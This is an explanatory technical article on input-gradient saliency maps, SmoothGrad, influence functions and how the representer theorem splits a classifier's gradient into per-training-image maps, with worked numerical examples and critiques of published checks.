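# Dividing an input-gradient saliency map among training points, and the reliability of smoothed gradients

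## Input gradients, training-data attribution and noise averaging

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affect a classifier's output. The simplest kind, called the input gradient or sensitivity map, is the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel, drawn as an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. These maps describe the trained network but don't show which training photographs gave it its sensitivities.

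Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) showed in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that, under certain conditions on training, the input gradient equals a weighted sum of maps, one for each training image. They drew their examples with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Readers of these maps therefore have to judge both what the division among training images means and whether the averaged gradient being divided is reliable.

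### A classifier in two parts

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, so it is convenient to cut them there. Everything before the cut is the feature extractor. It takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values, and returns the feature vector $f(x)$, the output of the last hidden layer. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes the logit

$$s_c(x) = w_c^\top f(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(x).$$

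A bias term would add a constant, which drops out of every derivative below. The softmax function turns the logits of all classes into probabilities. Gradient maps usually use the gradient of the logit rather than of the probability. Simonyan and colleagues explained why when describing a related technique, which builds an image that maximises a class score. They noted that a probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall.

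The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, with a row for each feature and a column for each pixel, so that $J_{kj} = \partial f_k / \partial x_j$. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x s_c(x) = J(x)^\top w_c.$$

An image of two pixels is enough to see this work. Let both values run from 0 to 1, and let the network have two features,

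$$f_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad f_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

with class weights $w = (1, 3)$. At the image $x = (0.52,\, 0.50)$ the features are $0.54$ and $0.02$, and the logit is $0.54 + 3 \times 0.02 = 0.60$. Both features are above zero, so the Jacobian has rows $(2, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the input gradient is $(2 + 3,\; -1 + 3) = (5, 2)$. If the first pixel brightens by 0.01, the logit rises by 0.05; the same change to the second pixel raises it by 0.02. The map would show the first pixel as the more important one.

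For a classifier that is linear in the pixels, this reading is straightforward because the gradient is the list of weights. For a deep network, the gradient is the slope of a linear approximation that holds only near the given image. When drawing their maps, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest across the colour channels, so the maps show how strongly each pixel affects the score but not in which direction.

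### Two questions about one prediction

People who want to explain a prediction usually ask either which pixels of the test image mattered or which training examples mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, call these feature attribution and training data attribution, and use a zebra example to illustrate the gap between them. A pixel map may highlight the stripes without showing whether the network learned stripes from zebras or from unrelated patterns. A ranking of training images may identify the most influential photograph, but not which region of it had the effect.

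An input gradient and a ranking of training images don't together determine how much of the network's sensitivity to each test-image pixel is due to each training image. Those contributions form a table with a row for each training image and a column for each pixel. The input gradient gives only the column totals. The ranking gives one number per row, which usually isn't the row total because it concerns the prediction rather than the prediction's gradient. Many different tables fit both sets of numbers. The decomposition by Yeh and colleagues fills in the entries, given a particular way of assigning responsibility.

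Gradient saliency and training-example influence do not reliably agree either. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared them on text, using the language model BERT. They deleted one word from a test sentence, recomputed which training examples were most influential, and measured the overlap with the original list. In sentiment analysis, the two measures were consistent. Deleting the word with the most positive gradient score left an overlap of 65.2% among the top 0.1% of examples, against 84.2% for a word of median score. In natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the most *negative* word changed the ranking most, leaving an overlap of 33.0%, against 46.0% for the most positive. The samples were small (50 and 30 test examples) and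 the results may not apply to images, but it would still be risky to infer one measure from the other.

### Influence functions

The standard tool for attributing a model's output to its training data is the influence function, a technique from robust statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. The influence function uses derivatives, rather than retraining, to estimate how the model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight in the training objective and the parameters moved to their new optimum.

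Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ training examples, and let $z$ be one of those examples. Add $\epsilon L(z, \theta)$ to the objective. The optimum then moves at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta),$$

and any output $F$ of the model, such as a logit or the loss on a test image, moves at the rate

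$$\frac{dF}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta F(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Removing the example altogether corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Its inverse converts the example's gradient into a change in the parameters. With a single parameter, $H$ is a number. If the example's gradient is 2 and the curvature is 4, the parameter moves by $-0.5\epsilon$, whereas a curvature of 0.5 lets it move by $-4\epsilon$. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points, because one example can move the parameters much further in directions that barely affect the loss on those points. Without this factor, the formula would reduce to a dot product between two gradients, a measure of similarity.

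The derivation assumes a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, with parameters exactly at the minimum. Deep networks violate all of these assumptions. Their Hessian may not have an inverse, so in practice one adds a small damping constant to its diagonal. Koh and Liang found that the predicted effects of removing an example closely matched the actual effects for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For deep networks, the predictions often match the results of retraining from scratch poorly. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced most of this mismatch to three sources: the formula starts from the trained network rather than a fresh initialization, damping penalises any move away from the current parameters, and real training stops before it reaches a minimum. In most networks, errors from the linear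 approximation and from solving for $H^{-1}$ approximately were at least ten times smaller.

So an influence score for a deep network does estimate something, though not what most readers would assume. It approximates how the trained network would shift if one pushed it to do without the example while holding its other predictions roughly in place. It is a poor guide to the network that would have emerged had the example never been there. (Koh and Liang's own check on a convolutional network, as it happens, restarted training from the already trained weights, which is the easier of these two comparisons.)

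### Why raw gradient maps look grainy

The input gradient of a photograph usually looks like a scatter of bright specks, denser around the object but present nearly everywhere, rather than an outline of the object. Much of the discussion is about the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The two features in the example above are ReLUs.

A network of such units is piecewise linear. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) explains that each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a flat-sided region of image space. Inside a region the network is a linear function, so the gradient is constant, and at a border it can jump. The distance from an image to the nearest border is the smallest value of $|a| / \lVert \nabla_x a \rVert$ over all units, where $a$ is a unit's input. In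 the two-pixel example, the second feature has $a = 0.02$ and a gradient of length $\sqrt{2}$, so the border is only 0.014 away. Darkening the first pixel from 0.52 to 0.49, a change no one would see, takes the image across the border. This switches off the second feature and changes the input gradient from $(5, 2)$ to $(2, -1)$, reversing the sign of the second pixel's gradient.

The same thing happens in trained networks of realistic size. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image along a short line toward a copy that looks identical to a human. The classification stayed correct all the way, but the derivatives at a single pixel swung widely. They conjectured that these local, essentially meaningless fluctuations cause the visible noise in saliency maps. Depth seems to make gradients less stable. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues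 (2017) proved that in untrained ReLU networks, the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs halves with every added layer, until the gradient as a function of the input resembles white noise. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, slow the decay to roughly one over the square root of the depth when combined with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activity. But this analysis holds at initialization, and they expect the effect to shrink during training.

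In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that for data such as photographs, where nearby pixels have similar values, sharp transitions in a network's function show up as fine-grained detail in its gradient map. This would link jumps between neighbouring images to specks among neighbouring pixels of one map, a connection that doesn't hold automatically. To test this, they trained networks that were identical except for how far they had rounded off the corner of the ReLU. Across Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of an ImageNet subset, with ten random seeds each, sharper corners gave maps with more high-frequency content on average. On this evidence, the grain is a property of the network and not a fault in how one computes the map.

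Not every speck in a gradient map marks a useful feature. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random noise, which can carry no information about the label. The trained network's gradient maps were still nonzero there, which they attribute to networks letting irrelevant features through their ReLUs instead of filtering them out. They call such maps "untruthful". I think a milder description fits better if the derivative is taken literally. The gradient correctly measures the score's slight response to those pixels, but it can still be a poor explanation of the score because that response is useless for the task.

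### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one point is erratic, an average over nearby points may be more informative. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes the input gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x s_c(x + z_k), \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smoothing does not change the network. The noise level $\sigma$ sets how wide a neighbourhood the average covers, and the number of samples $n$ sets how accurately the sample mean approximates the true average. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and saw little visible change beyond 50 samples, so a smoothed map takes about 50 gradient computations instead of one. They worked mainly with Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and noted that the ideal noise level varies from image to image.

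With $\sigma = 0.1$ in the two-pixel example, each feature contributes its slope in proportion to the share of noisy copies on which it is active, about 99% for the first feature and 56% for the second. The exact average gradient is about $(3.7, 0.7)$, and at the slightly darker image it is about $(3.4, 0.4)$. Averaging makes the change between the two images much smaller, but neither average resembles the network's gradient at either image.

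Smilkov and colleagues chose their 2017 settings by eye, for a balance between sharpness and the structure of the original image, because they had no ground truth to compare with. The noise scale also doesn't match the argument for averaging. The fluctuations they plotted occur under noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If those fluctuations are meaningless, that is a reason to average over that small scale. Noise at 10% to 20% of the pixel range is plainly visible, and averaging over it may no longer describe the network's behaviour at the original image.

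### Three meanings of "reliable"

Claims that smoothing makes gradient maps more reliable run together at least three properties.

One form of reliability is stability under retraining. A saliency map is stable in this sense if the map for the same test image changes little when the same kind of network is trained again, on other data from the same source or from another random initialization. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, formalise a version of this as the expected change in a map's error when a single training example changes, where the error is measured relative to the average map over training sets.

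Another is faithfulness to the model, meaning how well the map depicts what one particular network computes. For smoothed maps, Ye and Farnia use a narrow measure they call fidelity, which is the distance between the smoothed map and the same network's raw gradient. The raw gradient's distance is zero by definition, while $(3.7, 0.7)$ is about 1.9 from $(5, 2)$. Fidelity does not establish whether the raw gradient was a good account of the decision, as the random corner patches show.

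Saliency maps should ideally resist small input changes, meaning that if a network makes the same prediction for two nearly identical images, their maps should be roughly the same. Lee and colleagues point out that this differs from robustness of the prediction itself. A linear classifier with very large weights has a constant gradient, but a tiny perturbation can still flip its prediction.

None of these properties guarantees the others. A program that drew the same bright disc in the centre of every picture would be perfectly stable and resistant, but its maps would contain no information about any network. Two networks may also reach the same accuracy in different ways, in which case faithful maps should differ. Ye and Farnia therefore argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone debugging one network's mistake needs fidelity, while someone using a classifier to learn about the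 world, such as which region of an eye scan is associated with anaemia, needs maps that stay consistent after retraining. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs perturbed to fool it, made maps more stable under Gaussian input noise but could worsen a separate, output-side measure of stability.

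## How the gradient divides exactly among training points

If training penalises large weights in the last layer and runs until that layer stops changing, each class's weight vector $w_c$ is a weighted sum of the training images' feature vectors. Yeh and colleagues based their 2018 decomposition on this result, which can be proved by taking a single derivative. Substituting the sum for $w_c$ splits the input gradient $J(x)^\top w_c$ into one term per training image.

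### The representer theorem

Write $f_i$ for the feature vector of training image $x_i$, and suppose that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i + \lambda \sum_c \lVert w_c \rVert^2,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on image $i$ and $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty, known as an L2 penalty or weight decay. The weights $w_c$ affect $L_i$ only through the logit $s_c(x_i) = w_c^\top f_i$, whose derivative with respect to $w_c$ is simply $f_i$. At a stationary point the derivative of the whole objective is zero:

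$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_c(x_i)}\, f_i + 2\lambda w_c = 0.$$

Solving for $w_c$ gives

$$w_c = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\, f_i, \qquad \alpha_{ic} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_c(x_i)}.$$

The number $\alpha_{ic}$ is the representer weight of image $i$ for class $c$. Taking the dot product of both sides with a test image's features yields the logit,

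$$s_c(x) = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\, f_i^\top f(x),$$

and each term of this sum is a representer value, the share of the logit that belongs to one training image. It is large when the representer weight is large and the network's features for the two images are similar.

Older representer theorems describe the minimiser over a particular space of functions for kernel methods, which build a predictor from similarities to training points. Deep networks rarely reach a global minimum, but the argument above requires only a zero derivative in the last layer. The feature extractor can have any depth and need not have converged.

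The last layer, however, must have converged very precisely. Suppose training stops early and leaves a small nonzero derivative $r_c$ where the equation has zero. The same algebra then gives $w_c = \sum_i \alpha_{ic} f_i + r_c / 2\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.001$ the sum over training images differs from the true weights by 500 times the leftover derivative. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent keeps moving around a stationary point without converging to it, so Yeh and colleagues finish training the last layer with a more exact optimiser, such as gradient descent with a line search.

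For the usual classification loss, the cross-entropy of the softmax probabilities, the derivative $\partial L_i / \partial s_c$ is the predicted probability $p_c(x_i)$ minus the label, which is 1 for the image's own class and 0 for the rest. Hence

$$\alpha_{ic} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_i = c] - p_c(x_i)}{2\lambda n}.$$

With 50,000 training images and $\lambda = 0.001$, the denominator is 100. If the network gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.99 for cat, the photograph's weight for the cat class is 0.0001. A cat photograph with a probability of 0.30 has a weight of 0.007, seventy times as much. If the network gives this second photograph a probability of 0.60 for dog, its weight for the dog class is $-0.006$. The images that the network classifies poorly therefore have the largest weights, positive or negative. Features that come out of ReLUs are never negative, so their dot products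 aren't either, and each representer value has the same sign as its weight. Images of the class in question then raise the logit, and all others lower it. Yeh and colleagues call the two groups excitatory and inhibitory.

### From shares of the logit to maps

A training image's feature vector is a stored list of numbers, so it does not change when the test image does. Differentiating the logit with respect to the test pixels therefore acts only on $f(x)$, and

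$$\nabla_x s_c(x) = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\, J(x)^\top f_i.$$

The left side is the input gradient, and each term on the right is a training-point map. Each map is a weight times the gradient of the similarity $f_i^\top f(x)$. That gradient shows which pixels of the test image to change to make its features in the network more like those of training image $i$.

Take a test image of three pixels, the first two showing an object and the third its background. The network has two features, and the Jacobian is

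$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so feature 1 responds to the object and feature 2 to the background. There are three training images: A with features $(2, 0)$, B with $(1, 2)$ and C with $(0, 1)$. Their weights for the class are $0.5$, $0.3$ and $-0.4$.

| Training image | $J^\top f_i$ | Weight | Training-point map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 0) |
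| B | (1, 0.5, 2) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.15, 0.6) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | −0.4 | (0, 0, −0.4) |
| Sum | | | (1.3, 0.65, 0.2) |

The class's weight vector is $0.5\,(2,0) + 0.3\,(1,2) - 0.4\,(0,1) = (1.3,\, 0.2)$. Multiplying it by $J^\top$ gives the input gradient $(1.3, 0.65, 0.2)$, which is exactly the sum of the training points' shares.

B's map puts 0.6 on the background, twice what it puts on the brightest object pixel, because B pushed the class's weights toward the background feature. C pushed them most of the way back, so its map cancels most of B's contribution, and the full gradient has 0.2 on the background against 1.3 on the first object pixel. B's map is correct about B's contribution, but someone who saw only that map would wrongly conclude that the background matters most to the prediction.

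Showing only a few maps can hide this kind of cancellation. For each of two test images, a zebra and a moose, Yeh and colleagues drew four of the thousands of maps that sum to the gradient. They chose the training images by representer value, which does not measure how large a map is. If the test image in the example has features $(1, 0.01)$, the representer values of A, B and C are 1.0, 0.306 and $-0.004$. C would come last in any ranking by influence on the logit, yet it removes two thirds of B's background credit, because the gradient depends on how fast a feature changes rather than how active it is.

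Cancellation in saliency maps is mostly unmeasured, but a related quantity has been measured. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network to classify news texts. For each layer, they added up the sizes of the weight changes contributed by individual examples during training, then divided the total by the distance the weights actually moved. The ratio was 1,863 in the first layer and 2,966 in the last, so nearly all the contributions cancelled out. For the network's 102 bias parameters, it was 16,789. These ratios describe weight changes over a whole training run rather than maps at its end, and the researchers caution that their result for the last layer may not hold when only that layer is trained.

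Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, give a more direct reason for caution about short lists of training images. They rebuilt classifiers' outputs as sums of similarities to all the training points, using several definitions of similarity. With their preferred definition, no small group of images dominated the sum in any case they plotted, and most of the training set drove the decisions. They conclude that showing the top few images without the whole distribution can mislead. They think the even spread comes from dividing each similarity by the lengths of the two vectors. Representer values are not divided this way, so the warning may apply less strongly here.

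### One Jacobian for every map

All the training-point maps of a test image use that image's Jacobian. A training photograph contributes only its feature vector and its weight, so the position of an object in the photograph affects the map only through the features. If B's photograph has grass behind the animal and feature 2 responds to grass, B's map lights up wherever feature 2 responds in the test image, even if the test image contains no grass and something else excites that feature.

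The shared Jacobian also limits how much the maps can differ. In the example, the second pixel gets exactly half as much credit as the first, whatever the training image. In general, the maps span no more dimensions than the feature vector has. ResNet-50, the network behind the zebra and moose pictures, ends in 2,048 features, while its usual input has about 150,000 pixel values. Its maps are therefore combinations of at most 2,048 patterns fixed by the test image, however many training images there are.

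The variety may shrink further late in training, when the feature vectors of images in one class tend to bunch around their average, a phenomenon called neural collapse. Engel and colleagues suspect that this is why similarities between last-layer features pick out training images that are less conceptually related to the particular test image. By the formula, if all zebras had the same feature vector, their maps would all be the same picture at different strengths. Any other visible difference between two zebras' maps would have to come from the variation that remains after the collapse.

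### The weights sum to zero over classes

For each training image, the labels and the predicted probabilities both sum to 1 over the classes, so their differences sum to zero: $\sum_c \alpha_{ic} = 0$. If a training image adds sensitivity to one class at some pixel, it therefore removes the same total amount from the other classes at that pixel. Summing over training images shows that the weight vectors of all classes also sum to zero. The logits of every test image then sum to zero as well, or to a constant if the layer has a bias.

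This disposes of a well-known objection to logit gradients, provided that the network meets the theorem's conditions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed that one can add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit without changing any probability, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Every logit gradient changes by $\nabla g$. Since $g$ is arbitrary, they call individual logit gradients "meaningless on their own". But if the logits must sum to zero for every image, no such function can be added. One can then recover each logit from the probabilities, as

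$$s_c(x) = \log p_c(x) - \frac{1}{C} \sum_{j=1}^{C} \log p_j(x),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, and the gradient describes the classifier's probabilities after all.

This choice comes from the penalty. Adding the same vector to every weight vector doesn't change the loss, but the sum of their squared lengths is smallest when their average is zero. In a network trained without the penalty, the average need not be zero.

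### The same gradient, divided differently

Most classifiers, including ResNet-50, add a bias $b_c$ to each logit, and it is common to leave the biases out of the penalty. The theorem as Yeh and colleagues state it has no bias. Including one makes the division ambiguous in a way that is easy to derive. At a stationary point the derivative with respect to $b_c$ is zero as well, and since there is no penalty term to balance, that condition reads

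$$\sum_i \alpha_{ic} = 0.$$

For each class, the weights now sum to zero over training images. This is the most extreme form of the cancellation that the news classifier showed in its biases. It follows that one can subtract any constant vector $v$ from every training image's features without changing the total:

$$\sum_i \alpha_{ic}\, J^\top (f_i - v) = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\, J^\top f_i.$$

Each individual map, however, changes by $-\alpha_{ic} J^\top v$.

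Changing C's weight in the example from $-0.4$ to $-0.8$, so that the three weights sum to zero, shows how much this can matter. A natural choice for $v$ is the average of the three feature vectors, $(1, 1)$, because subtracting it compares each training image with the average one.

| Training image | Weight | Map from $f_i$ | Map from $f_i - (1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.25, −0.5) |
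| B | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.15, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| C | −0.8 | (0, 0, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.4, 0) |
| Sum | | (1.3, 0.65, −0.2) | (1.3, 0.65, −0.2) |

C's map changes from purely background to purely object. A's map, which covered only the object, is now as large on the background as on the first object pixel. Subtracting $v$ from the features and adding $w_c^\top v$ to each bias leaves the logits for every image, the loss and the penalty unchanged, so the new description of the network is also a stationary point. The theorem applies to both descriptions and gives a different division for each. One argument for leaving the features as they are is that zero then means a feature is absent. But that is still a choice of baseline, and a claim that one training image made the network sensitive to the background must also hold under the other choice.

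The penalty and the loss matter too. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) derives counterparts of the theorem for penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights. In these, the similarity between two points ignores the directions that the penalty has removed from the model. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) keeps the squared penalty but replaces the cross-entropy with the loss of a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to leave a margin between the classes. The last layer is again a weighted sum of training features, but images classified correctly by more than the margin have a weight of exactly zero. This leaves fewer training images to inspect, and a setting for the softness of the margin controls how many. *DualView* also draws heatmaps for single training images, on both the test image and the training image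 itself. It computes them with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gradients. This method passes a score back through the network in proportional shares.

Even when the conventions are settled, subtracting B's map from the total does not give the gradient of the network trained without B, because the weights of A and C would have been different. The division also treats the feature extractor as fixed, so it does not account for how the training images shaped $J$.

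### Refitting a network that has already been trained

Many networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their training had no penalty on the last layer or stopped before it converged. Retraining the whole network with a penalty might lead to a different solution, whose explanation would be of no use for the original. Yeh and colleagues instead freeze the feature extractor and refit the last layer alone. Its targets are the softmax probabilities of the given network, which take the place of the labels. The refitted layer minimises

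$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \Big( -\sum_c p_c^{\text{given}}(x_i) \log p_c(x_i) \Big) + \lambda \sum_c \lVert w_c \rVert^2.$$

This problem is convex, and the given weights make a good starting point. Without the penalty, an exact minimiser would reproduce the given probabilities on the training images. The paper also gives a loss with the matching property for ReLU outputs, so the same procedure works for a hidden layer.

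Going through the derivation again with the new targets gives

$$\alpha_{ic} = \frac{p_c^{\text{given}}(x_i) - p_c(x_i)}{2\lambda n}.$$

In a network trained with the penalty from the start, the representer weights measure how far the network's predictions are from the labels. After a refit, they measure the gap between the predictions of the given network and those of its refitted copy, so the labels affect them only through what the given network learned. Because the penalty shrinks the copy's parameters, the copy tends to be less confident than the given network. A training image therefore usually has a positive representer weight for the class that the given network *predicted*, whether or not that was its label.

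The two networks also cannot agree perfectly. If they did, every representer weight would be zero and so would the last layer. From the formula for $w_c$ one can work out the least disagreement that is possible:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \big| p_c^{\text{given}}(x_i) - p_c(x_i) \big|\, \lVert f_i \rVert \;\ge\; 2\lambda \lVert w_c \rVert.$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, feature vectors of length 10 and $w_c$ of length 1, an average gap of 0.0002 is enough, so the copy can match the original closely. But the weights are then ratios of two very small numbers, which is another reason the refit has to converge so precisely.

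The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the method could be classed as intrinsic, meaning that it explains a model built to be explainable, because it relies on a regularized last layer. The division is exact for the refitted network, but its accuracy for the original network depends on how closely the two networks match.

### Why matching probabilities are weak evidence

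Yeh and colleagues checked the match on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They refitted the last layer with $\lambda = 0.001$, rebuilt each softmax output from the sum over training images, and compared it with the actual output. The Pearson correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images, and the whole procedure took less than a minute. (Their notation leaves open whether "actual" refers to the given network or to the refitted one. In the latter case the check would establish only that the refit had converged.)

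Two networks can have a correlation near 1 without their probabilities matching closely. Most of the plotted points have probabilities close to 0 or 1, so networks that predict the same classes will correlate strongly even if they differ in other ways. Pearson correlation is also unchanged by linear rescaling. If every probability of 1 in the original became 0.7 in the copy and every 0 became 1/30, the ten classes would still sum to 1 and the correlation would be perfect.

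Engel and colleagues raise a similar complaint about this check and prefer a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two models order the images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a substitute model built from last-layer similarities came within 0.2 percentage points of the network's accuracy, but its rank correlation with the network's probabilities was only 0.63. That model rescaled the feature vectors and learned from the labels, so the figure does not measure the refit of Yeh and colleagues. It does show that a substitute can nearly match a network's accuracy and still order the images quite differently.

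Even if the probabilities matched closely, the gradients of the logits could still differ. One reason is that the softmax flattens out. With two classes, a lead of 10 between the logits gives a probability of 0.99995, and a lead of 20 gives one even closer to 1. The two look like the same point on a scatter plot, but their logit gradients may differ by a factor of two.

The freedom to add one function to all logits also matters here, because the given network's logits need not sum to zero. In the first version of the example, the refitted class has weights $(1.3, 0.2)$ and the map $(1.3, 0.65, 0.2)$. The given network might have had an extra $(0, 1)$ in the weight vector of every class. Its probabilities would be the same for every image, but its map would be $(1.3, 0.65, 1.2)$, with the background almost as bright as the object. The refit removes this common part without changing the probabilities.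 *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The altered network's logits depend heavily on one corner of its final pooling layer, but its softmax outputs are the same as before. The alteration badly distorts heatmaps computed from the logits and does not change those computed from the probabilities.

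Two networks can also have the same outputs on a set of images but different gradients at those images. Photographs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, and training constrains a network mainly along that sheet. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on all the data and an almost freely chosen gradient. Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Adding 400 to the weight on income and giving tax a weight of $-1000$ changes no applicant's score, but it makes gender look negligible in the gradient.

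A refitted last layer can differ from the original in the same way as the bank's model, with features in place of income and tax. If the training images' feature vectors leave some direction of feature space unused, the given network may have weight in that direction, left over from its initialization, that doesn't affect any training output. The refitted weights are a sum of training features, so they have no component in that direction. The probabilities agree, but the maps differ if the test image's Jacobian extends into the unused direction. The refit's map is arguably cleaner, since it leaves out sensitivities that the training data never constrained, but it is not the map of the network in use.

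The published check covers only the softmax outputs, but testing the gradients directly would take just one extra gradient computation per test image. The refit does not change the feature extractor, so both networks have the same Jacobian, and their gradients differ by exactly $J^\top (w_c - w_c^{\text{given}})$. To separate harmless differences from serious ones, one would first subtract the average weight vector over classes from the given weights.

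### Computing time

The practical advantage of representer values is their speed. After the refit, each one is a weight times a dot product, whereas an influence function requires a calculation with the inverse Hessian for every test image. Two groups have timed both methods, and the table gives their averages in seconds.

| Test | Refit, once | Representer values, per test image | Influence functions, per test image |
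|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7.09 | 0.10 | 267 |
| Yeh and colleagues, Animals with Attributes | 12.4 | 0.19 | 173 |
| Yolcu and colleagues, MNIST digits | 30.2 | 0.0007 | 795 |
| Yolcu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 65.5 | 0.0032 | 785 |

The advantage ranges from about 900-fold to over a million-fold. The larger ratios come from Yolcu and colleagues, who computed the training images' features in advance. They also restricted the influence functions to the last layer to make them feasible to compute.

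Yeh and colleagues also found that, for more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, every training image had an influence of exactly zero. Influence on the loss vanishes when the network is so confident that the loss is flat. Representer values cannot all vanish in this way, because they must add up to the logit.

These times cover ranking the training images, not computing maps. A training-point map is the gradient of $\alpha_{ic}\, f_i^\top f(x)$, so each one takes a backward pass through the network, and four maps smoothed over 50 noisy copies take 200 passes if computed separately. Getting the maps of all the training images takes less computation if one computes the Jacobian once, with one backward pass per feature, and multiplies it by each feature vector.

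## Decompositions that reach beyond the last layer

The representer sum accounts for each training image's contribution to the last-layer weights $w_c$ but treats the rest of the network as fixed. However, the input gradient is $J(x)^\top w_c$, and the network learned the features behind $J$ from the same images. Suppose an early layer learned to detect grass from photographs of cows in meadows. If the trained network classifies those photographs with near certainty, their representer weights are close to zero, so they get almost no credit for the sensitivity to grass that they produced.

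One way to include the earlier layers is to follow all the parameters through training and add up each training image's effect on the gradient. Another is to work out how the gradient would change if one image had slightly more weight in training. Some researchers have instead fixed other problems with the representer method but still use only the last layer.

### Two faults in the representer ranking

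In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) examined the lists of training images with the largest representer values for a small ResNet that tells horses from cars in CIFAR-10.

They found that the list depends on the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty in the refit. They explained one test image with four values of $\lambda$ between 0.00001 and 0.1. None of the top three training images under the weakest penalty appeared in the top three under any of the others. The given network may have been trained without a penalty, in which case it provides no reason to prefer one of these lists.

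They also found that the list hardly depends on the test image. Four test images from the same predicted class all had the same top three training images, in the same order. A representer value is $\alpha_{ic}\, f_i^\top f(x)$, so if the network gives all horses nearly the same feature vector $f(x)$, then $\alpha_{ic} f_i$ almost fixes the order. The maps still vary, because each test image has its own Jacobian. But anyone who draws maps only for the top few training images will draw them for the same few for every test image in that class.

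### Repairs within the last layer

Sui and colleagues replace the refit with a local expansion that needs no penalty. Let $W$ be the trained last-layer weights, where the gradient of the average loss is close to zero. Take a small step uphill to nearby weights $W^*$, where the loss is slightly higher. Expanding the gradient of the loss around $W^*$ gives

$$0 \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla_W L_i(W^*) + H\,(W - W^*),$$

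where $H$ is the Hessian for the last layer, and therefore

$$W \approx W^* - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H^{-1}\nabla_W L_i(W^*).$$

Each training image contributes one term of the sum, its share of the step back down to $W$. The remaining $W^*$ is split equally among the images, with $W^*/n$ going to each.

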